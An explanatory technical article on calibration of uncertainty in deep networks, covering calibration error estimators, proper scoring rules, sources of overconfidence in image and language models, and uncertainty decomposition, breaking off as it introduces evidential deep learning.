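# Calibration of uncertainty estimates in deep networks, and the dependence of post-hoc recalibration on held-out data

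## What it means for a confidence to be calibrated, and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model outputs and how often the predicted events happen. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on about 80% of the days for which it forecast an 80% chance of rain. The same standard applies to a classifier, which assigns an input such as a photograph or a patient record to one of several classes and attaches a probability to its answer. Doctors and engineers use that probability to decide whether to act on the answer or pass the case to someone else, so an inflated probability can do harm even when the classifier is accurate.

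Deep networks are often overconfident, meaning that their average confidence exceeds their accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on the same images. The 5-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. More recently, however, *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that large models trained in a single pass over their data are often well calibrated, and that fine-tuning tends to undo this.

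The usual remedy for miscalibration is post-hoc recalibration, which fits a function to correct a trained network's probabilities without changing the network. The best-known methods are Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling. All of them need held-out data, which are labelled cases that the network did not train on, and those cases limit how good the correction can be.

### From raw scores to a calibrated probability

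The last layer of a classification network outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Exponentiation makes every score positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If every logit were twice as large, the network would predict the same class with a confidence of 0.87. Confidence can change while accuracy stays the same, because accuracy depends only on the order of the logits and not on their size.

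Guo and colleagues define calibration for the top class. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $\hat{P}$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the true class. The network is calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

Full calibration is more demanding. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, a large benchmark of recalibration methods, require the whole vector of probabilities $f(X)$ to match the class frequencies among the cases that receive it:

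$$\mathbb{P}(Y = k \mid f(X) = q) = q_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every vector } q$$

Suppose a network outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three diseases in each of 1,000 patients, and 600 turn out to have the first disease, 100 the second and 300 the third. The confidence of 0.6 exactly matches the frequency of the first disease, but a doctor who used the other two numbers to choose the next test would look for the second disease, even though the third is three times as common.

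### Training, calibration and test data

Checking and correcting a network's calibration requires three separate sets of labelled cases. The training set is used to fit the network's weights. The calibration set, which the network never trains on, is used to fit the correction. The test set is used only to measure the result, because a correction scores too well on the cases used to fit it, having matched some of their chance patterns.

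In practice, researchers often use the middle group for more than recalibration. Guo and colleagues note that it can be the same set used to tune a network's settings. In the tabular experiments in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues split each dataset into 64% training, 16% validation and 20% test data, and used the 16% to decide when to stop training, to choose settings and to fit the recalibration. This saves data, but it means the calibration set has already had some influence on the network. Guo and colleagues also assume that all three groups come from the same distribution. Shuffling one dataset before splitting it ensures this, but the data a network receives in use may come from a different distribution.

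### Expected calibration error

A network rarely outputs exactly the same confidence twice, so nobody can look up how often it was right at, say, 0.8137. The standard way round this is to sort the test predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over $M$ bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the $n$ cases:

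$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of cases in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the fraction of them that the network got right, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average confidence. For example, suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80% of those right, and it gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% right. The ECE is then $0.6 \times |0.8 - 0.9| + 0.4 \times |0.6 - 0.6| = 0.06$.

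In this form, ECE covers only the top class, so it can overstate how much recalibration helps. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) applied histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin, to a network trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes. The ordinary ECE fell by about 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015. When they computed the error separately for each class and averaged the results, it fell by only about 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181.

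Binning can also hide errors. Suppose half the cases in a bin have a confidence of 0.81 and a true rate of 0.86, and the other half have a confidence of 0.86 and a true rate of 0.81. Every prediction is off by 0.05, but the bin adds nothing to the measured error because its average confidence equals its average true rate. With unlimited data, binning can understate the true error but cannot overstate it.

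With limited data, a stronger opposing bias raises the measured ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model is tested on 1,000 cases spread evenly over 15 bins, with a true accuracy of about 0.8 in each, then each bin holds about 67 cases. The fraction of right answers in a bin has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 67} \approx 0.049$, and the average absolute deviation is about four fifths of that, or 0.039. ECE averages absolute deviations, so positive and negative ones don't cancel, and the measured error is about 0.04 when the true error is zero. With ten times as many test cases, it would be about 0.012.

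Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, tested expected calibration error (ECE) under realistic conditions. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model with confidences like those of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and drew a million samples of 200 cases each. ECE with the usual 15 equal-width bins was systematically large, even though the model's true calibration error was zero.

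*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the overestimate can differ from model to model, which can distort comparisons. In the arithmetic above, if the true rate is 0.99 instead of 0.8, answers scatter much less and the spurious gap is about 0.01. Two perfectly calibrated models can therefore differ by 0.03 in measured ECE only because one faces easier cases.

### Estimators proposed since

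One repair is a debiased estimator, which keeps the bins but computes the expected excess from the data and subtracts it. In the example, sampling noise adds about 0.0024 to the squared gap in each bin. The debiased estimate can be slightly negative, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of cases, and they propose an estimator that keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They also tested which of three recalibration methods each estimator would select for ten trained networks. Ordinary ECE selected the same method as their best reconstruction of the true error for three networks, and the new estimator did so for seven. Because there were only ten networks and the reconstruction is itself a fitted curve, the size of this difference is less certain than its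 direction.

No estimator of calibration error can work for every model and every dataset. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a precise version of this result for the squared form of ECE in two-class problems. If a model's outputs cover some interval around a value $c$, then for any estimator there is a data distribution on which its average is wrong by at least $c(1-c)/2$, however large the sample. Near an output of 0.5, for example, a model is calibrated if the labels are coin flips, but badly wrong if the label is fixed at each output and jumps erratically between 0 and 1 from one output to the next. The data look the same in both cases because, with continuous outputs, each value appears only once.

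Any usable estimator has to rule out such jumps. Chatterjee and Barber's estimator, rankECE, does so without bins. It sorts the cases by predicted probability $Z$, takes each case's residual $Y - Z$ (outcome minus prediction), multiplies the residuals of neighbouring cases and averages the products. For a calibrated model, neighbouring residuals are unrelated and the products average out to zero. Where the model is overconfident, neighbouring residuals tend to have the same sign, so the products are positive on average. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it falls short by at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ measures how much the calibration gap moves up and down across the range of outputs.

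### Proper scoring rules and refinement

Calibration error, even when measured perfectly, does not show how informative a forecast is. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, observes that a forecast of the base rate, meaning the overall frequency of an event, is always reliable (his word for calibrated) but not very informative.

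Proper scoring rules capture both qualities. A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on the predicted probability and the outcome. It is proper if predicting the true probability minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other prediction does. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper. The two-class Brier score is the squared difference $(p - y)^2$ between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Log loss, on which most classification networks train, is $-\log$ of the probability given to the class that occurred.

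Bröcker proved that the expected value of any strictly proper score splits in two. Let $C$ be the true frequency of the outcome among cases that receive the prediction $f(X)$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(f(X), C)]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(C)]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance and $e$ a measure of remaining randomness, both fixed by the choice of score. For the two-class Brier score, $d$ is the squared difference and $e(C) = C(1-C)$. The refinement term is small when predictions separate the cases into groups whose outcomes are nearly certain.

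The 1,000 predictions from before show the split at work, with "the network's answer is right" as the event:

| Forecast | ECE | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.192 | 0.198 |
| Always 0.72, the overall accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| The network after correcting 0.9 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.192 |

The useless constant prediction beats the network on ECE and ties with the corrected version. The Brier score ranks all three sensibly, so *CalArena* ranks recalibration methods by how much they lower the Brier score and uses ECE only as a diagnostic.

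The bottom row also shows how much loss recalibration can remove. Berta and colleagues prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the calibration term equals the loss that the best possible post-processing of the outputs would remove, and that refinement is the loss left over. No correction can reduce refinement, because the corrected number contains no information about the case that the original lacked. A correction that keeps different outputs different leaves refinement unchanged, while one that maps different outputs to the same value can increase it.

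Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, turn this identity into an estimator. They fit a recalibration function on four fifths of the test cases, measure how much it lowers the loss on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been held out once. A poor function removes too little of the calibration error, so on average the estimate cannot exceed the true value. To estimate the absolute gap that ECE targets, they use a proper loss that changes with the prediction.

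They then compared estimators on real classifiers' predictions for tabular data, with new labels drawn from a known calibration curve. In two-class problems, most estimators that fit and measure on the same cases overestimated the absolute error in 69 to 98% of draws, compared with 13 to 34% for the V-ECE variants. V-ECE tied with ECE using 15 equal-count bins for overall accuracy in estimating that error. With three or more classes, V-ECE was clearly more accurate, but it still typically recovered only about 72% of the absolute error. Many of the two-class models were close to calibrated from the start, and every estimator does worst on such models.

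### Two kinds of uncertainty behind one probability

A calibrated confidence of 50% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that looks at an X-ray and assigns a 50% probability that the bone will need a cast. The scan itself may be ambiguous, so that half of all patients with such a scan end up in a cast. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, and more training data will not remove it. Or the scan may be clear to an expert, but the model cannot tell which of two clear-cut diagnoses applies. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it.

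A second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible probabilities, can represent this difference, while a single probability cannot. For the ambiguous scan, it puts all its weight on 0.5. For the scan the model cannot read, it puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1. A common way to get such a distribution is to train several networks from different random starts, called a deep ensemble, and treat each network's output as one possible probability.

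Let $\theta$ be a probability drawn from the second-order distribution and $\bar\theta$ its mean, which is the prediction a user sees. For a yes-or-no outcome, the law of total variance gives

$$\underbrace{\bar\theta(1-\bar\theta)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The other common split uses Shannon entropy $H$, which measures uncertainty in bits:

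$$\underbrace{H(\bar\theta)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar\theta) - \mathbb{E}[H(\theta)]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and $\theta$: how much one would learn about the outcome by finding out which probability is the right one. For an ensemble, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) sets out, it is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members. Three second-order distributions with the same mean of 0.5 divide up as follows:

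| Possible probabilities, equally weighted | Variance: aleatoric + epistemic | Entropy in bits: aleatoric + epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.25 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.21 + 0.04 | 0.88 + 0.12 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 + 0.25 | 0 + 1 |

The entropy and variance splits both come from strictly proper scores. *probly* (2026) explains that every such score yields a split, with log loss giving the entropy version. The Brier score gives the variance version. The two versions can differ on which case is more uncertain. Two ensemble members at 0.4 and 0.6 have the same variance as two at 0.8 and 1.0, but the mutual information is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.11 bits for the second. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) treats this dependence on location as a drawback of mutual information, notes that mutual information also does not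 peak under complete ignorance, and uses variance instead. But variance does not peak under complete ignorance either, at least if ignorance means that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. That distribution has a variance of 0.083, compared with 0.25 for one divided equally between 0 and 1.

Both formulas are identities that hold for any second-order distribution a method produces, so neither ensures that the epistemic estimate is correct. The calibration measures described above depend only on the distribution's mean. All three rows of the table predict 0.5, so they receive the same ECE and the same Brier score on any test set. Suppose the members of an ensemble share a blind spot and all predict 0.5 for scans that a specialist could easily read. If half of those patients need casts, the predictions are perfectly calibrated, but the ensemble's epistemic estimate is zero even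 though all of the uncertainty is epistemic. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, points out that classical calibration does not evaluate epistemic estimates and proposes a separate criterion for them, epistemic calibration.

More test data with one label per scan would not distinguish truly ambiguous scans from an even mixture of clear ones. As Ahdritz and colleagues point out, both produce half "cast" labels and half "no cast" labels. Two independent labels per scan would distinguish them, because two doctors disagree about half the time on the ambiguous scans and never on the clear ones. Crowdsourced image labels can supply such pairs, but patient outcomes cannot, because each patient's outcome happens only once.

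## Training experiments that show when networks become overconfident

An early comparison found neural networks well calibrated. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, trained ten kinds of model on eight yes-or-no problems, using 4,000 training cases for each. They drew reliability diagrams by sorting test cases into ten bins by predicted probability and plotting how often the event happened in each. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The networks' points followed it closely, and recalibration seemed to help a little on only one of the eight problems. Boosted trees and support vector machines instead pushed predictions towards the middle of the range, while naive Bayes pushed them towards 0 and 1.

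The diagrams make the networks look somewhat better calibrated than they typically were, because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained networks of many sizes and plotted only the best-calibrated one for each problem. The diagrams show that a small network can be well calibrated, but not how often this happens.

### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues looked for the changes in network design and training that had made calibration worse. They worked mainly with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and with ResNets, deep networks in which shortcuts carry signals past blocks of layers. They varied one setting at a time and measured the ECE:

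- They added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer. The ECE grew substantially with depth.
- They kept a ResNet at 14 layers and added filters to each layer. The ECE grew substantially with width too.
- They added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range, to a 6-layer network. Accuracy improved slightly and calibration got worse, whatever the learning rate.
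- They increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in a 110-layer ResNet. The ECE kept falling well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

The last result means that anyone who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will choose too little of it for good calibration.

Guo and colleagues also measured the ECE of several standard designs, each trained on 45,000 images and tested on 10,000:

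| Network | Layers | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 5 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| DenseNet | 40 | 3.3% | 10.4% |
| Wide ResNet | 32 | 4.5% | 15.0% |
| ResNet | 110 | 4.6% | 16.5% |

*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports that a wide ResNet had an average confidence of 87% on CIFAR-100 but an accuracy of 72%. This 15-point gap accounts for nearly all of the expected calibration error (ECE), so the network was overconfident at nearly every confidence level.

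The designs differ much less on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Part of the reason is that average confidence cannot exceed 100%, so it can exceed accuracy by at most the error rate. On photographs of house numbers, a 152-layer ResNet had an error rate of only 2% and an ECE of 0.4%. A low ECE on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a design is well calibrated in general.

Guo and colleagues also tracked a 110-layer ResNet as it trained on CIFAR-100 with a method that skips layers at random. After 250 passes over the data, they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value, and both the test error and the test log loss dropped immediately. During the rest of training, the test log loss rose again, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network's predicted probabilities therefore got worse even as its classifications became more accurate. Most likely, the calibration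 term of the log loss grew by more than the refinement term shrank.

### Why logits keep growing

Guo and colleagues explain the rise in confidence by what happens once a network classifies almost every training case correctly. It can then lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. A two-class example shows the size of the effect. Let the margin $m$ be the logit of the right class minus the logit of the wrong one. The log loss on that case is

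$$\log(1 + e^{-m})$$

which gets smaller as $m$ grows but never reaches zero. Suppose that every training case is right with margin $m$. On the test data, the network is equally confident, but only 80% of its answers are right. The other 20% have a margin of $-m$, so the average test loss is

$$0.8\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.2\log(1+e^{m})$$

| Margin | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
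| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.20 |

Doubling the margin from 3 to 6 removes almost all of the remaining training loss but nearly doubles the test loss. Test accuracy is 80% in every row. Test loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, where confidence equals accuracy, but nothing in the training data indicates that the margin should stop there. The slope of the training loss, which equals the confidence minus one, is $-0.047$ at a margin of 3 and $-0.0025$ at 6, so the pressure towards larger logits weakens but never disappears.

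By the same arithmetic, test loss can rise while errors become rarer. With a margin of 3 and 71% of the test answers right, the test loss is 0.92. With a margin of 6 and 73% right, it is 1.62, because the extra confidence in the remaining wrong answers raises the loss far more than the two-point gain in accuracy lowers it.

This account fits the other experiments. A larger network can fit all of its training cases, after which it can reduce the training loss only by increasing the margins. Weight decay works against this because larger logits usually require larger weights, and at some point the penalty on the weights exceeds the small reduction in training loss.

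### Newer image networks

Larger and more accurate networks are not always more overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compiled measurements on 180 models from 16 families and found no general worsening of calibration in image networks after 2017. On ImageNet photographs, three recent families were both accurate and well calibrated compared with the networks that Guo and colleagues had tested, even before any correction. One was BiT, a family of large ResNets. The other two, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, do not use convolutions, the sliding filters that ResNets rely on.

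Within most families, larger models still had a somewhat higher ECE. In one pair of Vision Transformers, for example, the larger model had a lower error rate than the smaller one (11.8% vs. 19.4%) but a higher ECE (1.7% vs. 1.0%). Guo and colleagues had found a trend in the same direction, but the effect here is small.

Minderer and colleagues tested whether pretraining explained the differences between families. They compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The number of images had no consistent effect on ECE, with or without temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data. After scaling, the ECE was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% for a small BiT model, and 2.7%, 3.1% and 2.4% for a larger one. The length of pretraining did matter. In one comparison, longer pretraining lowered the error rate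 from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised the ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%.

The 1.85% figure is almost identical to the 1.86% that Guo and colleagues reported for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet after temperature scaling. The two groups binned their predictions differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, their similarity suggests that the older and newer ResNets differed mainly in the overall scale of their logits, which a single temperature can correct.

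Measurement problems limit how much these small differences mean. Sampling noise in ECE favours accurate models and grows with the number of bins. Minderer and colleagues used 40,000 test images in 100 equal bins. With that setup, a perfectly calibrated network would have a measured ECE of about 0.9% if it were 95% accurate in every bin, and about 1.6% if it were 80% accurate. Among the BiT models, they found a nearly linear relation between ECE and error rate, but its direction depended on the number of bins. The ranking of model families is more reliable than any such trend because it largely held up under the Brier score and log loss.

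Differences in calibration between two architectures can also come from label smoothing rather than the architectures themselves. Label smoothing is a training method that lowers the target for the right class slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over all classes. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family whose developers had used it, was strongly underconfident. Minderer and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of smoothing and confirmed that it lowers confidence.

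### When minimising a proper loss gives calibration

Networks trained on log loss, a proper scoring rule, can still be badly calibrated, yet minimising the same loss again on held-out data corrects much of the miscalibration. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) call this an apparent paradox in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. They say the classical explanation is overfitting, but add that modern networks can overfit without losing accuracy on new data.

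*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network is calibrated when no gentle correction of its outputs would lower its expected loss on new data, even if those outputs are far from the true probabilities. A gentle correction changes an output $v$ to $v + \eta(v)$, where $\eta$ never changes faster than $v$ does. A network could plausibly compute such a correction with a few more layers. The identity between calibration error and removable loss in the previous section instead allows any correction.

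Let $\mathrm{pGap}$ be the largest reduction in expected squared loss that a gentle correction can achieve. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - f(X))\,\eta(f(X))\bigr]$$

where $\eta$ ranges over the same slowly changing functions, with values between $-1$ and $1$. This error is large if the network's mistakes lean in a consistent direction over some range of outputs. They proved that

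$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2 \le \mathrm{pGap}(f) \le 2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f)$$

For example, if no gentle correction lowers the squared loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar pair of bounds holds for log loss when the corrections are applied to the logits.

By the same theorem, a model can reach the lowest proper loss its form allows and still be miscalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with one input $x$ and two equally common classes. In class 0, $x$ is spread evenly from $-3$ to 1, and in class 1 it is spread evenly from $-1$ to 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below $-1$, 0.5 between $-1$ and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. The curve with the lowest log loss gives a probability of about 0.79 at $x = 0.9$, where the true value is 0.5, and about 0.83 at $x =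 1.1$, where the true value is 1. Even unlimited data would not fix this miscalibration. Correcting the output would fix it, but logistic regression has no further layer that could compute the correction.

Błasiok and colleagues argue that if a simple correction could noticeably lower the loss, training would probably have found it already. They proved a version of this for an idealised procedure that minimises the squared loss plus $\lambda$ times a measure of the network's complexity. If adding a gentle correction raises the complexity by at most 1, then the best network has a $\mathrm{pGap}$ (the most that such a correction could lower the loss) of at most $\lambda$, because otherwise the corrected network would have a lower total. They only conjecture that ordinary training behaves like this procedure.

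These results concern the loss on new cases, but training minimises the loss on the training set. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why older and newer networks behave differently. The image networks of 2017 fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their training loss could keep falling while their test loss rose, as it did in the 110-layer ResNet. When a network trains on a massive dataset, the two losses are nearly the same, so training minimises both. The BiT experiments fit this explanation less well, since raising the number of pretraining images from 1.3 million to 300 million had no consistent effect on calibration. But all of those models finished their training on the same ImageNet photographs, which may have affected calibration more than the number of pretraining images did.

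### Overconfidence with few parameters

Overfitting by very large networks is not the only source of overconfidence. Bai and colleagues studied logistic regression under conditions that should suit it perfectly. The inputs are $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, the labels really do follow a logistic model, and the number of training cases $n$ is much larger than $d$. They proved that when $n$ and $d$ are both large, the fitted model is overconfident at every probability $p$ between 0.5 and 1:

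$$p - \mathbb{P}(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) \approx C_p\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0$$

The overconfidence comes mainly from estimation error. The fitted weights point in a slightly wrong direction, so part of each case's score is noise. High scores are partly due to this noise, so the true probabilities of those cases are on average closer to 0.5 than the model's outputs. With ten times as much data, the gap is about a tenth as large, but the model is still overconfident.

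Simulations with 100 inputs and between 400 and 10,000 training cases matched the formula closely. Bai and colleagues also fitted a logistic model to five classes of CIFAR-10, using 25,000 images with 3,072 input values each, and found that it was overconfident. They then replaced the real labels with random ones drawn from the fitted model, so that a logistic model had exactly the right form, and refitted it. The refitted model was more overconfident than the first, and its overconfidence cannot have come from the mismatch between model and data seen in the three-step example.

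Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident depends on the shape of the function that turns scores into probabilities. If the function flattens steadily above a score of zero, as the logistic curve does, the model is overconfident everywhere. Bai and colleagues constructed a function that first steepens. The model fitted with it was underconfident, but only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

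These results are compatible with the good calibration that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found for logistic regression. Their problems had between 14 and 200 inputs and 4,000 training cases, so $d/n$ was at most 0.05. The theorem shows that a model can be overconfident without having more parameters than data. It does not cover deep networks, and it assumes no regularisation, although regularisation generally shrinks the gap. Adding parameters does not always make calibration worse. Mattei and Loureiro cite theoretical work on logistic regression in which calibration changes direction as the number of parameters grows relative to the data.

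### Language models before and after post-training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in large amounts of text. This stage minimises log loss and produces a base model. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which can include fine-tuning on example answers, optimisation towards answers that people prefer, and reinforcement learning.

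The simplest test of calibration uses multiple-choice questions and treats the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's forecast. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 among the evidence that base models are typically calibrated on the next token. Open questions are harder to test, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled 50 answers to each question from the model and grouped them by meaning. They scored the largest group's answer as right or wrong and used that group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

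More than 650 evaluations covered models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The evaluations used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. When base models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

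Reinforcement learning can produce overconfidence by a different route from overfitting. Suppose a model gives answer A to 70% of its samples and answer B to the rest, on questions of a kind where A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. Log loss is lowest if the model keeps these proportions. Now suppose that training gives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If the model answers A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

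$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. A model trained only for this reward would always answer A. Its measured confidence would be 100%, while its accuracy on such questions would still be 70%. More training data would not change this, because the reward is not a proper scoring rule.

To separate the effects of the stages of post-training, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first was the base model, trained with log loss. The second had further training on example answers, again with log loss. The third had that further training and then direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones and is not a proper loss. The third model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Fine-tuning therefore does not necessarily ruin calibration,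 and the choice of loss seems to matter.

Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, also worsened calibration on the mathematics problems. Base models became underconfident. On a set of grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but its lead over the alternatives was often small. If 60% of the samples are right and the rest contain various mistakes, the measured confidence is only 60% even though the most common answer is right. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones.

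Nakkiran and colleagues explain both patterns by extending the theory of Błasiok and colleagues. Suppose a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. It could lower its log loss by slightly reducing the probability of every phrasing of its most probable answer. But it generates text one token at a time, so it has to begin this adjustment with the first token, before it has produced an answer. That requires predicting the distribution of its own answers, which is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but much less so for a problem that takes ten steps to solve.

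They tested this by training small add-on modules for Qwen base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. The underlying model tended to be well calibrated where the module predicted well. This agreement is more striking because the test does not use the correct answers. However, the test covered only one model family and one dataset, and several steps of the theory still lack proofs.

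Mattei and Loureiro are a little more cautious, describing pretrained language models as "somewhat well-calibrated" until reinforcement learning or chain-of-thought reasoning disturbs their calibration. The measurements by Nakkiran and colleagues date from 2025, before the release of today's leading models. They also concern the spread of repeated answers, so they do not show whether the confidence a model states as a percentage is accurate.

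### How far the experiments identify causes

Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality", although they varied one setting at a time. Their depth experiment does support the narrow causal claim that adding layers under that training recipe raised the ECE, but it does not show how. A deeper network may fit its training set sooner and then spend more of a fixed training schedule enlarging its margins. Comparing networks of different depths at the point where each reaches its lowest test loss would help to separate this effect from depth itself. The weight-decay experiment and the training curve show that calibration can change a great deal without a change in the number of layers.

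Comparisons between published models are harder to interpret because the models differ in many ways at once. Minderer and colleagues showed that model size and pretraining do not fully explain why Vision Transformers are better calibrated than BiT models, and they suggest that architecture explains the rest. But the two families' training may also differ in other ways that, like label smoothing, affect confidence.

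Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the contrast in calibration between language models and image classifiers to what developers monitor. Those who train language models watch the test loss and stop before it rises, while those who train image classifiers watch the error rate and often continue past that point. This explanation agrees with the training curve from 2017, but the two kinds of model also differ in their data, their size and the number of times they are trained on each example, and these differences could also explain the contrast.

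The three Mistral models come closer to a controlled experiment because they share a starting point, but preference optimisation changed the training data as well as the loss. Fine-tuning the second model on only the preferred answers, with ordinary log loss, would show how much of the harm to calibration came from the data.

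## Proofs about what a training loss can teach about epistemic uncertainty

Evidential deep learning trains a single network to estimate its epistemic uncertainty along with its prediction. The network outputs the parameters of a second-order distribution and is trained on ordinary data, with one label per input. The main motive, as *probly* notes, is to save computation. A deep ensemble needs several training runs and several passes per prediction, while an evidential network needs one of each. Since 2022, however, a series of proofs has shown that the usual training losses do not make the network's uncertainty estimates reflect its actual epistemic uncertainty.

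### Two ways to score a second-order distribution

For a yes-or-no outcome, an evidential network outputs two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They define a Beta distribution over the probability $\theta$ of a "yes", with

$$\bar\theta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\theta) = \frac{\bar\theta(1-\bar\theta)}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

The sum $\alpha+\beta$ acts like a number of observed labels. Beta(1,1) is uniform, while Beta(100,100) has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.035. For more than two classes, the network outputs one parameter per class, and these define a Dirichlet distribution. For numerical outcomes, it outputs four parameters that define a normal-inverse-gamma distribution over the mean and variance of a Gaussian.

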